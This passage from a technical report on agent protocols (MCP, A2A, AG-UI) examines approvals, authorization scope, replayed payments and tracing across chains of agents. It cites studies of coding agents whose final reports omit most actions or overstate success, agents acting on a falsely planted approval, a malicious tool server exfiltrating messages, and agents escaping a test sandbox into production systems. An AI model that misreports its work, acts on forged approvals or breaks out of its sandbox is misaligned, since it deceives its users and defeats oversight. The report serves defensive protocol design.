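2. The host fetches the page, which it can do before any tool runs, and can review its code.
3. When the model calls the tool, the host opens the page and passes it the tool's arguments and result.
4. The page shows the traveller the fare and a "Pay" button.
5. The traveller taps the button, and the page asks the host to call the payment tool. The host can ask for approval before it forwards the call.

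The server therefore writes the words and draws the buttons. The host controls the frame around the page and the messages that leave it, under these isolation rules:

- The page MUST run in a sandboxed frame, which prevents it from accessing the rest of the app. If the host is itself a web page, it MUST add an intermediate layer with a different web origin.
- The page can't connect to outside websites by default. The server can declare the domains it needs, and the host MUST block all others.
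- The page can request the camera, microphone, location or clipboard, but the host doesn't have to grant access.
- The page communicates with the host through structured messages, which the host can log.
- The host MUST reject the page's calls to tools that the server has reserved for the model.

These rules protect the app from the page, but Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that the page "can still display misleading content" and advise hosts to mark its boundaries clearly. However, a server can request that the host omit the visible border.

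Reviewing the page in advance helps only partly. The host can fetch the layout before the tool runs, but the prices and terms arrive later with the tool's result, and the page's code controls which of them the user sees.

The AI model may not have access to what the page shows either. Salomon and colleagues recommend giving the model a text version of the result and putting the page's data in a separate field that the model doesn't receive. If the text version contains only "Ticket: £54", a traveller who asks the assistant "Will I have to pay anything later?" could get a wrong answer.

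### Does the page need consent to call a tool?

MCP Apps doesn't require the host to ask the user before forwarding a tool call from the page. Salomon and colleagues say the host MAY ask for further approval, and the launch post by Model Context Protocol (2026) says hosts "can require" it. The release-candidate post sounds stricter, saying that every action from the page "goes through the same audit and consent path as a direct tool call".

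These statements are compatible because MCP only recommends consent for direct tool calls. If a host runs direct calls without asking the user, "the same path" means the page's calls run without asking too.

The server can't make up for a missing prompt. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation for Ruby developers, consent is the host's responsibility, and the server receives an ordinary tool call. That call doesn't prove the traveller tapped anything, because a page can also call tools to refresh its own data.

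The page can also add a message with the role `user` to the conversation, and asking for consent is again optional. The chat history could then contain "Yes, add the membership" as though the traveller had typed it.

MCP Apps is the furthest of the three from the signature requirement, because its pages are active content, which static formats were meant to exclude. But it has one advantage over A2UI, which is that the payment call passes through the host, and the host can show the traveller the call's exact arguments in a prompt that the server didn't write. Salomon and colleagues also suggest that hosts keep a hash of each page. In a dispute, the hash, the tool's result and the payment call could together help reconstruct what the traveller saw.

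### How accurate are summaries written by agents?

In A2UI, and often in A2A and AG-UI, an agent writes the sentence the user approves. The best evidence on how well agents describe their own actions comes from the reports coding agents write when they finish a task.

Agents' final messages to users leave out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the agents' logs in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, and an AI model that read only the final message could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

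A report can reasonably omit some actions, since users don't want to read about every file an agent opened. Omitting one of the few actions that are hard to undo matters more. About 0.3% of the actions in these sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. A user who had approved the plan would therefore be least likely to notice the largest departures from it.

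Some reports are also wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated the agent's success. For example, one agent said its change ensured that database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command.

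Both studies used the same collection of coding sessions, so they don't independently confirm each other. A summary of one pending payment is also much easier to write than a report on hours of programming, and may contain fewer errors. But it has less room for detail, and the user may not be able to undo the payment.

Mistakes can also spread when one agent writes a summary for another. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives an example in which a summary reported that someone had conditionally approved renaming an item, although the record showed that the person had since withdrawn the approval. In a related test, the researchers planted a false approval in the summaries, and the next agent took the tempting action in 53 of 142 runs. When they replaced the false approval with neutral wording, this happened once.

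### Do people notice the difference?

People can miss a substitution even when it changes a document's purpose. In an experiment in *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), an AI system replaced a cancellation letter with one that only asked for a suspension. Of the 60 participants in this group, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 sent a cancellation letter and 8 sent nothing.

Not all 45 were deceived about what they were sending. Afterwards, 34 of them said their final intention was to suspend, so the AI may have changed their minds or they may have adjusted their answer to match the letter. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. Counting completed tasks wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 87% of this group sent a letter, compared with 88% of a group whose AI system complied.

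*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests approval screens directly. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so even an approval prompt that shows the exact arguments doesn't reveal the problem.

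The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
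| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact transfer and described the attachment as "built from raw invoice rows". It linked that description to the relevant log steps and left the user to judge whether the transfer was acceptable.

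Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it better is less certain. After adjustment, the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% credible interval ranges from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People also approved slightly fewer harmless requests as the screens became more detailed, and they found the two most detailed screens considerably more demanding.

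Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Users of real products would see far fewer unsafe requests, so they might read less carefully.

The study also assumed that the stated consequence was correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that people could trust a confident but wrong statement too much, and they propose testing whether users would catch one. Their design takes its facts from a separate record of tool calls instead of the agent's own account. An assistant can keep such a record of its own calls, but the office manager's assistant doesn't have one for the work inside B and C.

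Even an accurate screen becomes wrong if the action changes afterwards. Hossain and colleagues report that security research on coding agents shows the action a user approves can differ from the one the software executes. They recommend checking again if the arguments change after the user has reviewed them.

### When is a richer screen worth it?

The case for richer screens is that some consequences are hard to explain with a sentence and a checkbox. A page could show the traveller a timeline with £54 today and £9.99 on the same day of every month from January. It could also compare three fares side by side or show a seat map. Someone deleting files could sort them by date and open one before deciding.

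The study gives some support for this. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when shown the log and 7 of 30 when shown the statement of the consequence. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed for these cases, and a small diagram or a step-by-step explanation might work better. MCP's flat forms have no place for either, but an MCP Apps page could show both.

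The same freedom lets a seller display "£54" in large type and the monthly charge in small grey type at the bottom. A richer screen is most trustworthy when whoever designs it has no stake in the user's answer. For a purchase, the assistant's maker is more likely to meet that condition than the rail operator, though a maker that earns commission has a stake too.

A sensible compromise is to let the server's page help the traveller choose and have the host draw the final confirmation. The traveller would pick a seat and a fare on the operator's page, tap "Pay", and then see a plain prompt listing the payee, the amount due today and any later charges. The extra tap makes more sense for payments and deletions than for choosing a seat. The host would also need the charges in a form it recognises. Standard fields for the amount, currency and frequency of each charge would let any host write "then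 £9.99 a month" without relying on the server's wording. The server could still leave out a charge or give the wrong amount, but the traveller would have a record of the terms it had stated.

A rich screen also requires a host that can display it. In Model Context Protocol, the page is optional, and tools return text to hosts that can't show it. In the office manager's chain, carrier D could design an excellent page about the €480, but agent C has no screen and would receive only the text.

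## What does an approval authorize, and for how long?

An approval can be ambiguous even when the screen is accurate and the user reads it carefully. Suppose an on-call engineer has asked an agent to fix a slow checkout page, and at 14:22 the agent asks for approval to restart a service called `payments-api`. The engineer approves, the agent restarts it, and at 14:40 the service fails again. The agent can't tell from the approval whether the engineer meant "restart it once" or "restart it as often as you need to", and a second restart could interrupt customers who are paying.

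### What A2A leaves open

A2A 1.0 standardizes when an agent asks for authorization but doesn't define what an approval authorizes. Draft section 7.6.4, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves an authorization's scope, format, validity and revocation to the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension.

The draft answers part of the engineer's question. As Ghumare explains, an agent must not assume that a credential from one interruption covers later messages on the same task. If the engineer writes "It's down again, please fix it", the earlier approval doesn't cover a second restart unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for it. But if the agent notices the failure itself and restarts the service without a new message, this rule doesn't settle whether the earlier approval covers the restart.

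In August 2026 the section covering this was still only a draft, so an agent could reuse one approval all afternoon and still conform to A2A 1.0. Leaving the meaning of an approval to each company makes some sense, because companies enforce permissions with different systems, but an engineer asked to approve something can't tell from the request which rules apply.

### Four properties of a usable approval

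To settle the matter, an approval needs four properties:

- The exact action, here restarting `payments-api` in production.
- The agent that may take it, so that another agent with a copy of the approval can't use it.
- A time limit on the action.
- Protection against a second use.

The three protocols cover these unevenly:

| | MCP 2026-07-28, elicitation | A2A 1.0, authorization request | AG-UI 1.0, interrupt |
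|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The answer matches a question, and the sealed state SHOULD tie it to the original call | No field for the operation | `toolCallId` can point to the proposed call and its arguments |
| Agent | The server that asked MUST tie the question to the client and the user | A credential sent through A2A SHOULD work only for the agent that asked; no such rule for a plain "yes" | No field that limits an approval to one subagent |
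| Time limit | On the answer only | None | On the answer only (`expiresAt`) |
| Second use | The server has to prevent it | The agent has to prevent it | The guide requires repeated answers to be harmless |

The time limits in MCP and AG-UI control how long the user has to answer, not how long the agent has to act. If the traveller approves the email to Priya five minutes before the deadline and the mail service is down, the agent could send it the next day, when the arrival time in the email may be wrong.

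Users often approve a whole tool server once, when they install it, with no end date. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. The server then got the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages. In another case, users gave a GitHub server blanket access to their accounts, which let compromised tools copy material from private repositories into public ones.

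An approval should also identify the person who gave it. According to *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an account by an engineer at the data company Eon published by the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person making a request. An agent two links down the chain may therefore receive an approval without knowing who gave it.

### How one approved payment can run twice

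Under MCP 2026-07-28, a client answers a question by sending the original call again. This makes a familiar network problem more serious:

1. The traveller accepts the £54 fare, and the client repeats the `book_ticket` call with the answer and `requestState`.
2. The server takes the payment and books a seat.
3. The phone enters a tunnel, so the server's reply doesn't arrive.
4. The client can't tell whether the server received the call, so it sends the call again.
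5. The seal is intact, the state hasn't expired, and the user and arguments match. The server takes another £54 and books a second seat.

The usual protections for `requestState` don't catch this request, because they detect changes and it hasn't changed. The `id` on each call, which only matches a reply to its request, doesn't help either.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an alarm for 07:00 is idempotent, but charging a card isn't. An idempotency key fixes this by giving every attempt at one payment the same unique value:

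```json
{
  "name": "book_ticket",
  "arguments": {
    "day": "Saturday",
    "max_price": 60,
    "idempotency_key": "b81e-52c7"
  }
}
```

The tool's developer would have to add this argument. The server saves the key with the result of the payment. When the key arrives again with the same arguments, the server returns the saved result, and the traveller gets the ticket they have already paid for. If the arguments differ, the server should refuse the call.

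All copies of the server must share one list of keys. Each copy has to claim a key before it takes the payment, or two simultaneous attempts could both find the key unused. A server that takes payments therefore needs the kind of shared storage that MCP's stateless design was meant to spare developers.

If the AI model fills in the arguments, it may invent a new key when it retries after an error, and the server will treat the retry as a new purchase. It is safer for the server to put its own order number in the sealed `requestState`, so every repeat of the answered call carries the same number. This still fails if the client starts again from the first call, because the server then issues a new order number and asks the traveller again. A message such as "You already have a ticket for this train" would help at that point.

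MCP's Tasks extension reduces the risk, since the client doesn't repeat the tool call to answer a question and the server should ignore a repeated answer. But if the reply with the task's identifier gets lost, the client may call the tool again and create a second task. In A2A, an agent could receive the same "yes" twice, though it could recognise the copy by its message identifier. A2A also allows agents to deliver the same webhook notification more than once, so Ghumare tells developers to make the receiving program idempotent. Otherwise the assistant might ask the traveller the same question twice.

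In May 2026, the NSA warned that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, leaving it to other specifications and to client developers, who may overlook it. The agency's guidance recommends that messages include an expiry time and data for detecting replays, and that a cryptographic signature tie each request to its time and context. The guidance cites MCP 2025-11-25, in which answering a question didn't require a second tool call. The warning matters more under the current version, which does require one.

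### Turning a tap into a token

Even a precise approval has little effect if only the assistant has a record of it. The service that performs the action also needs a record it can check.

Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets an application get limited access to a user's account without the user's password. An authorization server records the permission and issues an access token, which the application presents with each request. In MCP, the permission may have to cross several systems. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes deployments with a user, a host, multiple servers and authorization servers, and other services behind them.

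*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, applies OAuth to agents. Under the draft, an agent MUST NOT treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation has to be tied to an authorization server grant that the service can verify.

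One way to do this is a protocol called CIBA. The agent asks the authorization server for permission, and the server sends a notification to an authenticator app on the user's phone. If the user approves, the agent receives a token. The rail operator then doesn't have to rely on the assistant's claim that somebody tapped "accept", and a script that fills in MCP forms can't supply the approval by itself. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA doesn't work well for confirmations in the middle of a task, when most of the questions in agent protocols arise, and say these may need more design work.

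The draft also recommends transaction tokens, which come closer to covering the exact action. A service exchanges a broad access token for a short-lived one tied to a single transaction and its details, such as the amount. Someone who stole the token for a £54 payment couldn't use it to pay £540. But these tokens are meant for passing a request between the internal parts of one service or organisation. To call another company's service, an agent has to get a new access token from that company's authorization server.

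### Task-based access control

AGNTCY's task-based access control lets an administrator list the tools an agent may call and mark any of them "Needs Approval". Calling a marked tool triggers a notification to a registered device. The software checks the policy at every call, so a second restart should produce a second approval request. A policy change can also take effect on the next call, without waiting for a token to expire.

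This part exists today, but it doesn't yet tie permission to a task, despite its name. AGNTCY calls it "standing authority" because the rule applies to everything the agent does. A rule for a tool called `restart_service` covers every service the tool can restart. If the notification shows only the tool's name and not the call's arguments, the engineer might not learn which service is about to be restarted.

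AGNTCY's proposed next step is an approval bound to one A2A task. This is a shortened version of its sample, with simplified identifiers:

```json
{
  "sub": "alex@example.com",
  "exp": 1786459927,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcO...4I" },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "5c2a" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "actions": ["restart"],
      "datatypes": ["service:payments-api"]
    }
  ]
}
```

`sub` identifies the engineer, and `cnf` identifies a cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds, so a stolen copy is useless without the key. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 14:52 UTC, half an hour after the pause in AGNTCY's example.

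The sample has three of the four properties, but it doesn't limit the number of restarts. The agent could restart `payments-api` again at 14:40 and 14:45. AGNTCY recognises that the final design needs a rule about reuse as well as an expiry time.

AGNTCY also still has to build the link between its approval step and A2A's `AUTH_REQUIRED` state, and an extension that lets a caller name the operation it wants. Naming an operation could only narrow what the caller may do, because otherwise an agent could gain permission for an operation just by naming it.

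AGNTCY argues for narrower authority by citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for anything that would help them solve a benchmark. Narrow credentials might have limited what they could reach after escaping, but no approval rule would have closed the previously unknown software flaw that let them out.

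A2A extensions can also define narrower kinds of authorization. The A2A Project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets an agent request a digitally signed proof during a task. The reseller's agent could ask for proof that the traveller has a railcard instead of access to the whole railcard account.

### Approving a purpose or a budget

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) would let the user approve a purpose. The agent writes a "mission" in ordinary language, such as "Get to the wedding by noon on Saturday for under £60", and lists the tools it wants to use. The user approves the mission through a "person server", a service the user chooses to represent them. Each time the agent requests access to something, the person server compares the request with the mission and a log of earlier requests.

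AAuth handles the second property well because the agent signs every request with its own key. Unlike most of today's approval screens, it also lets the user ask a question before consenting, such as "Can I get my money back?", and the agent can explain or change its request.

The first property is weaker because somebody has to judge whether a purchase fits the mission. Hardt allows either a person or an AI to make that judgment, and an AI could misjudge the user's wishes, as the automatic reviewers in coding tools do. The draft's definition of a mission includes the time of approval but no end date. The person server would also hold a revealing record of what the user's agents had done.

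*OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mechanical approach, in which a lead agent obtains one token for a group of agents and a narrower token for each member. In the paper's example, the group may make 100 calls to read or update two resources, while one member may only read one of them and make at most 20 calls. The members' limits can't add up to more than the group's, so the lead agent can't gain authority by recruiting more members.

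Setting `max_calls` to 1 would limit the engineer's approval to one restart. But a call limit doesn't replace an idempotency key. If the reply gets lost, the agent has used its only call and can't safely repeat it to find out what happened. If the call also had a key, the service could return the original result without restarting anything again.

Narrow approvals also mean more questions, and people tire of answering them. *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), another IETF draft, instead collects the permissions for a whole workflow into one consent. That seems reasonable for reading a calendar and searching for trains, but a separate approval is worth the interruption before restarting a production service or buying a non-refundable ticket.

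### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published as version 0.1 in September 2025, deals specifically with purchases. Ghumare describes payment authorization as a layer that runs beside A2A, so an A2A task doesn't automatically gain AP2's protections.

AP2's "mandates" are digitally signed statements of what the user has agreed to. These details are from version 0.1, and later versions may use different names.

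If the user is present, the merchant signs a cart containing the items and the price. The user reviews the cart and signs their approval on their device, producing a cart mandate. If the rail operator later tried to charge £59 for the £54 ticket, the signed cart would show the discrepancy.

A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance. It states what the agent may buy and when the mandate expires, and it can limit the purchase to certain merchants or to refundable items. Before going to dinner, the traveller could authorize the agent to buy a refundable Saturday ticket from the rail operator, with the mandate expiring at 22:00. The non-refundable £54 fare would fall outside the mandate, so the agent would have to ask. Version 0.1 focused on purchases with the user present and left full support for absent users to later versions.

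The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. The bank can consider this when deciding whether to allow the payment.

Mandates are the most exact of these approvals, and they provide evidence if a payment is disputed. A signature alone doesn't prevent a second payment, though, because a copy of a signed mandate is as valid as the original. The merchant or payment provider still has to record which mandates it has used.

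### Taking back a yes

Suppose the traveller authorizes the purchase until 22:00 but gets a lift from a friend at 20:40. Whether they can withdraw the approval depends on how the ticket service checks the token.

Some services check the token's signature and expiry time themselves. This is fast, but if the traveller changes their mind, the service may still accept the token until 22:00. Others check with the authorization server that the token is still valid, so they can refuse the next purchase. This adds a delay and makes the service depend on the authorization server being available.

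Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, which limit the damage if nobody revokes them. They also describe signals that an authorization server can send to tell other services that a permission has ended. A service that receives a signal must stop using its saved copy of the permission. *AAP* (2026), a separate draft, proposes spreading revocations between organisations within a fixed time. In Song and colleagues' design, the lead agent revokes each member's token when that member finishes its part of the work, so the user doesn't have to remember to do it.

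The NSA found that MCP 2025-11-25 didn't set its own rules for revoking tokens or controlling their reuse. No form of revocation can reverse an action already taken, such as a restart or a ticket purchase.

### What is available now?

| Approach | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AGNTCY's approval for named tools | Released |
| AGNTCY's approvals bound to an A2A task | Proposed; AGNTCY doesn't issue them yet |
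| Kasselman and colleagues' OAuth guidance | IETF draft that combines finished standards, such as CIBA, with other drafts |
| Hardt's AAuth | Draft |
| Song and colleagues' group tokens | Experimental draft |
| AP2 0.1 | Published specification with sample code |

The drafts are still changing quickly. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Hardt's AAuth has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, and that an unrelated proposal to extend OAuth is also called AAuth. An IETF group on software identity is now working on AIMS, the identity system that Kasselman and colleagues describe. The IETF's OAuth group discussed several proposals in autumn 2026, but Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a discussion there doesn't make a proposal a standard.

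Developers can prevent the worst mistakes without waiting for these drafts. A tool server can already require an idempotency key, refuse to act on an old approval, and word its approval prompt as "Restart payments-api once, before 14:30?" instead of "Restart payments-api?"

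## What can the user see of agents further down the chain?

After someone approves an action, the work continues out of sight. The user may want to know how it is going while there is still time to step in, and a few current facts in plain language are enough for that. The operator, an engineer at one of the companies in the chain, may later want to reconstruct what happened, perhaps because the user has complained, and needs detailed records with matching identifiers. The 2026 changes to MCP helped the operator more than the user.

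### What each protocol reports

Suppose the office manager has accepted losing the €480, and shipping agent C now needs a van for the following Thursday. C calls `find_van`, a tool on carrier D's server that checks six depots one after another.

Under MCP 2026-07-28, C can ask for updates by including a `progressToken` in its call. D's server may then send notifications in the format set out in Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026):

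```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
  "params": {
    "progressToken": "van-1",
    "progress": 5,
    "total": 6,
    "message": "5 of 6 depots checked, no van free yet"
  }
}
```

The total and the message are optional. The server can also ignore the token and send nothing, so silence might mean the tool is stuck or only that it doesn't report progress. The `progress` number MUST rise with every notification. This keeps a progress bar from moving backwards, but a server retrying the same depot for the fifth time can't report this without raising the number. If the connection breaks, C loses the request along with the updates and has to call again, because Model Context Protocol no longer supports resuming a broken stream.

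Progress reporting is less structured for longer jobs. The Tasks extension doesn't support the progress notifications that let an app show a progress bar for a shorter tool call. It provides only a status and an optional `statusMessage`. Chang and McCaffrey suggest using the message to describe progress, but an app can't reliably draw a progress bar from text such as "Checked most of the depots".

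A2A 1.0 has two kinds of update. A status update contains the task's state and, optionally, a message and a timestamp. An artifact update delivers output, in pieces if necessary, so C could add each available van to a growing shortlist. Partial output is often better evidence of progress than a message, because the client can inspect it. Neither kind of update has a standard field for percentage complete or expected finishing time.

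The A2A rules on how much an agent must report are hard to reconcile. An agent that streams a task MUST provide "immediate feedback on progress and intermediate results", but the stream may contain "zero or more" updates after the first description of the task. A client that reconnects may also miss status messages, according to the A2A Protocol.

AG-UI can show much more, since its events cover tool calls, shared data, plans and summaries of reasoning. An AG-UI guide written before version 1.0 also strongly recommends that agents divide complex work into named steps. But in this chain, the events come from assistant A. A can report in detail how it handed the delivery to purchasing agent B, but after that it can report only what B passes on.

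### What is left after two A2A hops

By 10:10, D's tool has checked five of the six depots and found nothing. A and B are polling for updates. Each company could follow its protocol and still produce these messages:

| Link | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|
| D to C, MCP 2026-07-28 | 5 of 6 depots checked, no van free yet |
| C to B, A2A 1.0 | `WORKING`, "Looking for a van for Thursday." |
| B to A, A2A 1.0 | `WORKING`, with no message |
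| A to the app, AG-UI | The step "Rebooking the delivery" has started |

The office manager sees a step that has been running for ten minutes, while C has enough information to tell that the search will probably fail. If the office manager had that information, they could already be phoning another carrier.

B may reasonably have left out C's message, because a purchasing agent handling a dozen orders receives many small updates, and most don't matter to anyone upstream.

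AG-UI's `RAW` event could preserve more of the detail, because it can carry another system's event unchanged, with a label for its source. If B relayed C's updates, A could put them in its stream as `RAW` events, but the app would still have to know how to display them.

A can also show how old its information is without help from the other companies, because it can record when B's state or message last changed. "Purchasing agent: working, last update 10:01" is more useful than a spinning icon.

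### Why agents may keep their work private

One of the guiding principles of A2A 1.0 is "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without having to share their thoughts, plans or tool implementations. The project's README gives security and the protection of intellectual property as the reasons (A2A Protocol).

In C's case, the commercial reason is that its business may consist of knowing which carriers to try and in what order. If C had to publish its plan, B could go straight to D next time.

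An agent that lists its internal tools shows attackers what they could try to hijack. Opacity also keeps the protocol simple. C's developers can replace its AI model or tools without B's developers having to change anything, and nobody has to design a standard way to describe plans that suits every kind of agent.

An A2A task state gives the user a rough idea of what an agent is doing, but the user may not learn why or what it will do next, because agents may withhold their plans and reasoning. If C chooses a carrier that costs €90 more, the office manager can't tell whether the cheaper ones were full or C earns a commission.

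However, the principle permits secrecy without requiring it, and much of what the user needs isn't secret. C can report that five of the six depots have no van without revealing anything about its model or prompts. A future version of A2A could require agents to report what they have tried, what they have spent and when they will give up, while letting them keep their methods private. The difficult cases are those where the user needs a fact that an agent wants to keep secret. For example, the office manager needs the carrier's name if the furniture goes missing, but C may want to hide that name from B.

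### Which tasks are still running?

If the office manager's laptop breaks partway through, the agents may carry on working, so the manager first needs to find out from a new laptop which jobs are still open.

In A2A 1.0, agent A can use `ListTasks` to ask agent B for every task in the `WORKING` state, the tasks in one conversation, or those whose status has changed since a given time. The most recently updated tasks come first, with up to 50 on a page by default.

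B returns only the tasks that its client, A, is allowed to see. If A logs in to B with one company account, the list may cover all of A's customers, and A has to pick out the office manager's tasks. The list includes `buy-4`, the task A gave to B, but not `ship-9`, which B gave to C. An A2A task has no standard field that points to the tasks an agent has handed on, so A can't use the list to follow the work down the chain.

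MCP 2026-07-28 has no standard way to list the tasks running on a server, since the Tasks extension dropped `tasks/list`. Chang and McCaffrey advise clients to save task identifiers in durable storage so that polling can resume after a crash, but this doesn't help if the only copy was on a laptop that broke. A user who suspects that an app has started a task can't check with the server either, because only the app has the identifier.

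In return, a server can't accidentally reveal one caller's tasks to another. This is a good trade for servers without user accounts. A server with accounts could still offer an ordinary tool such as `list_my_searches`, though other companies' apps wouldn't recognise it as a task list.

### Joining the operator's records

The next day, the office manager complains that the app showed nothing useful for twelve minutes, and an engineer at A investigates. A, B and C each have records of their own part, which the engineer needs to combine.

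Trace context makes this possible. It consists of identifiers passed along with requests so that records from different systems can form one history. The record of one piece of work is called a span, and all the spans in one job share a trace ID. In MCP 2026-07-28, C would add the identifiers to its call to D like this, using the sample value from Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026):

```json
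"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace ID, the ID of C's span, and a flag indicating whether C may have recorded that span. These are the three companies' records, with each ID cut to four characters:

| Kept by | Trace | Span | Parent span | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `0af7` | `b7ad` | None | Ask B to rebook the delivery | 10:00:00–10:12:09 |
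| B | `0af7` | `53ce` | `b7ad` | Ask C to find a van | 10:00:02–10:12:07 |
| C | `0af7` | `00f0` | `53ce` | Call D's `find_van` | 10:00:05–10:12:04 |

The trace ID shows that the records belong to the same job, and the parent IDs show which request led to which. C's call to D took 11 minutes 59 seconds, and everything else added only ten seconds.

Several MCP development kits already passed on these trace identifiers before the 2026 release. SEP-414 added the practice to the specification and fixed the key names. Without fixed names, one library might have used `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent` and the next program wouldn't have found it, breaking the trace (Model Context Protocol). The release-candidate post describes a trace that runs from the host through the server to whatever the server calls and appears as one tree (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but including the identifiers is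 optional.

A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* (June 2025 copy) recommends passing trace IDs in HTTP headers, and Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* repeated the advice in March 2026. C therefore has to copy the trace ID from the header of B's request into the `_meta` field of its own call to D. If C's developers forget this step, the trace splits.

Long MCP tasks can also split a trace. mcpkit's *ext/tasks*, an implementation of the Tasks extension, starts a new trace for a task's work because the work outlasts the call that created it. The new trace links back to the original call. An engineer who didn't follow the link would see a call that finished almost at once. This tracing is off unless the server's developer turns it on.

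### From MCP's own logs to OpenTelemetry

MCP also has a logging feature that lets a server send log messages to the client, but version 2026-07-28 deprecates it. Servers on the user's computer should write to their standard error output instead, and structured records should go through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and software for traces and logs.

OpenTelemetry suits operators, who can put MCP records alongside those from their other systems. But MCP's log messages went to the client, where an app could have shown the user a line such as "Depot 5: no van". OpenTelemetry records go wherever the server's operator sends them, which is seldom the user's screen.

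OpenTelemetry has conventions for naming agents' work, so that `invoke_agent` means the same in B's records as in C's. A span can include the agent's name, the model, the token count and any error. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, system instructions and chat history are opt-in. This protects private data, but the default records would show that B called C without showing what either wrote.

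In April 2026, the conventions listed eight standard operations, such as invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving data, but none for asking a person a question. Developers can add their own operation names. If they don't, a twenty-minute wait for an answer from an office manager who is in a meeting may look like a slow agent.

The names may still change. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked as in development and had no official release as of 21 August.

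### When one vendor's records are missing

If B ignores the trace context and starts a new trace, C's record will have a different trace ID. The engineer at A then sees twelve minutes spent inside B and nothing below it. If B passes on the identifiers but keeps its own record private, the engineer can't find the parent listed in C's record, but the trace ID still shows that C worked on this job.

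Aion, which publishes a tracing extension for A2A, tells servers to match up their data in shared logging or tracing systems and not to return trace data in A2A responses. This works well within one company. But A, B, C and D share no such system, and companies rarely open their records to each other. The engineer therefore has to ask B for the records that match the trace ID, and B has to ask C for its matching records.

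Some vendors will have good reasons to remove trace data at their boundary. The data can identify related requests, and an accompanying field called `baggage` can carry other information, such as a customer number. The names in the records are weak evidence of who did the work, because MCP clients and servers report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them.

Missing records make failures harder to explain. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) tested methods of identifying which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail. Its benchmark included the agents' inputs and context, whereas earlier ones contained only outputs. Full traces improved accuracy by up to 76% over partial ones. However, the benchmark assumes a developer with access to the whole system, which the engineer at A doesn't have.

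The cancelled €480 delivery shows why inputs matter. B's question to A looks reasonable until somebody compares it with the message B received from C, which contained the word "non-refundable". A can't make that comparison because it doesn't have C's message.

Even complete records may not settle who was responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that allows more than one defensible answer and includes the expert annotators' reasons. B deleted the warning about the €480, but an expert could also blame A for asking the office manager to give up a paid delivery without checking whether the firm would get its money back.

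## Can the user stop or redirect work already under way?

If the office manager learns in time that the search for a van is failing, they may want to stop or change it. Software for all three protocols can request a stop, but the agent or server that receives the request may keep working. Changing work in progress is harder, and only A2A 1.0 gives the client a standard message for it.

### How to ask for a stop

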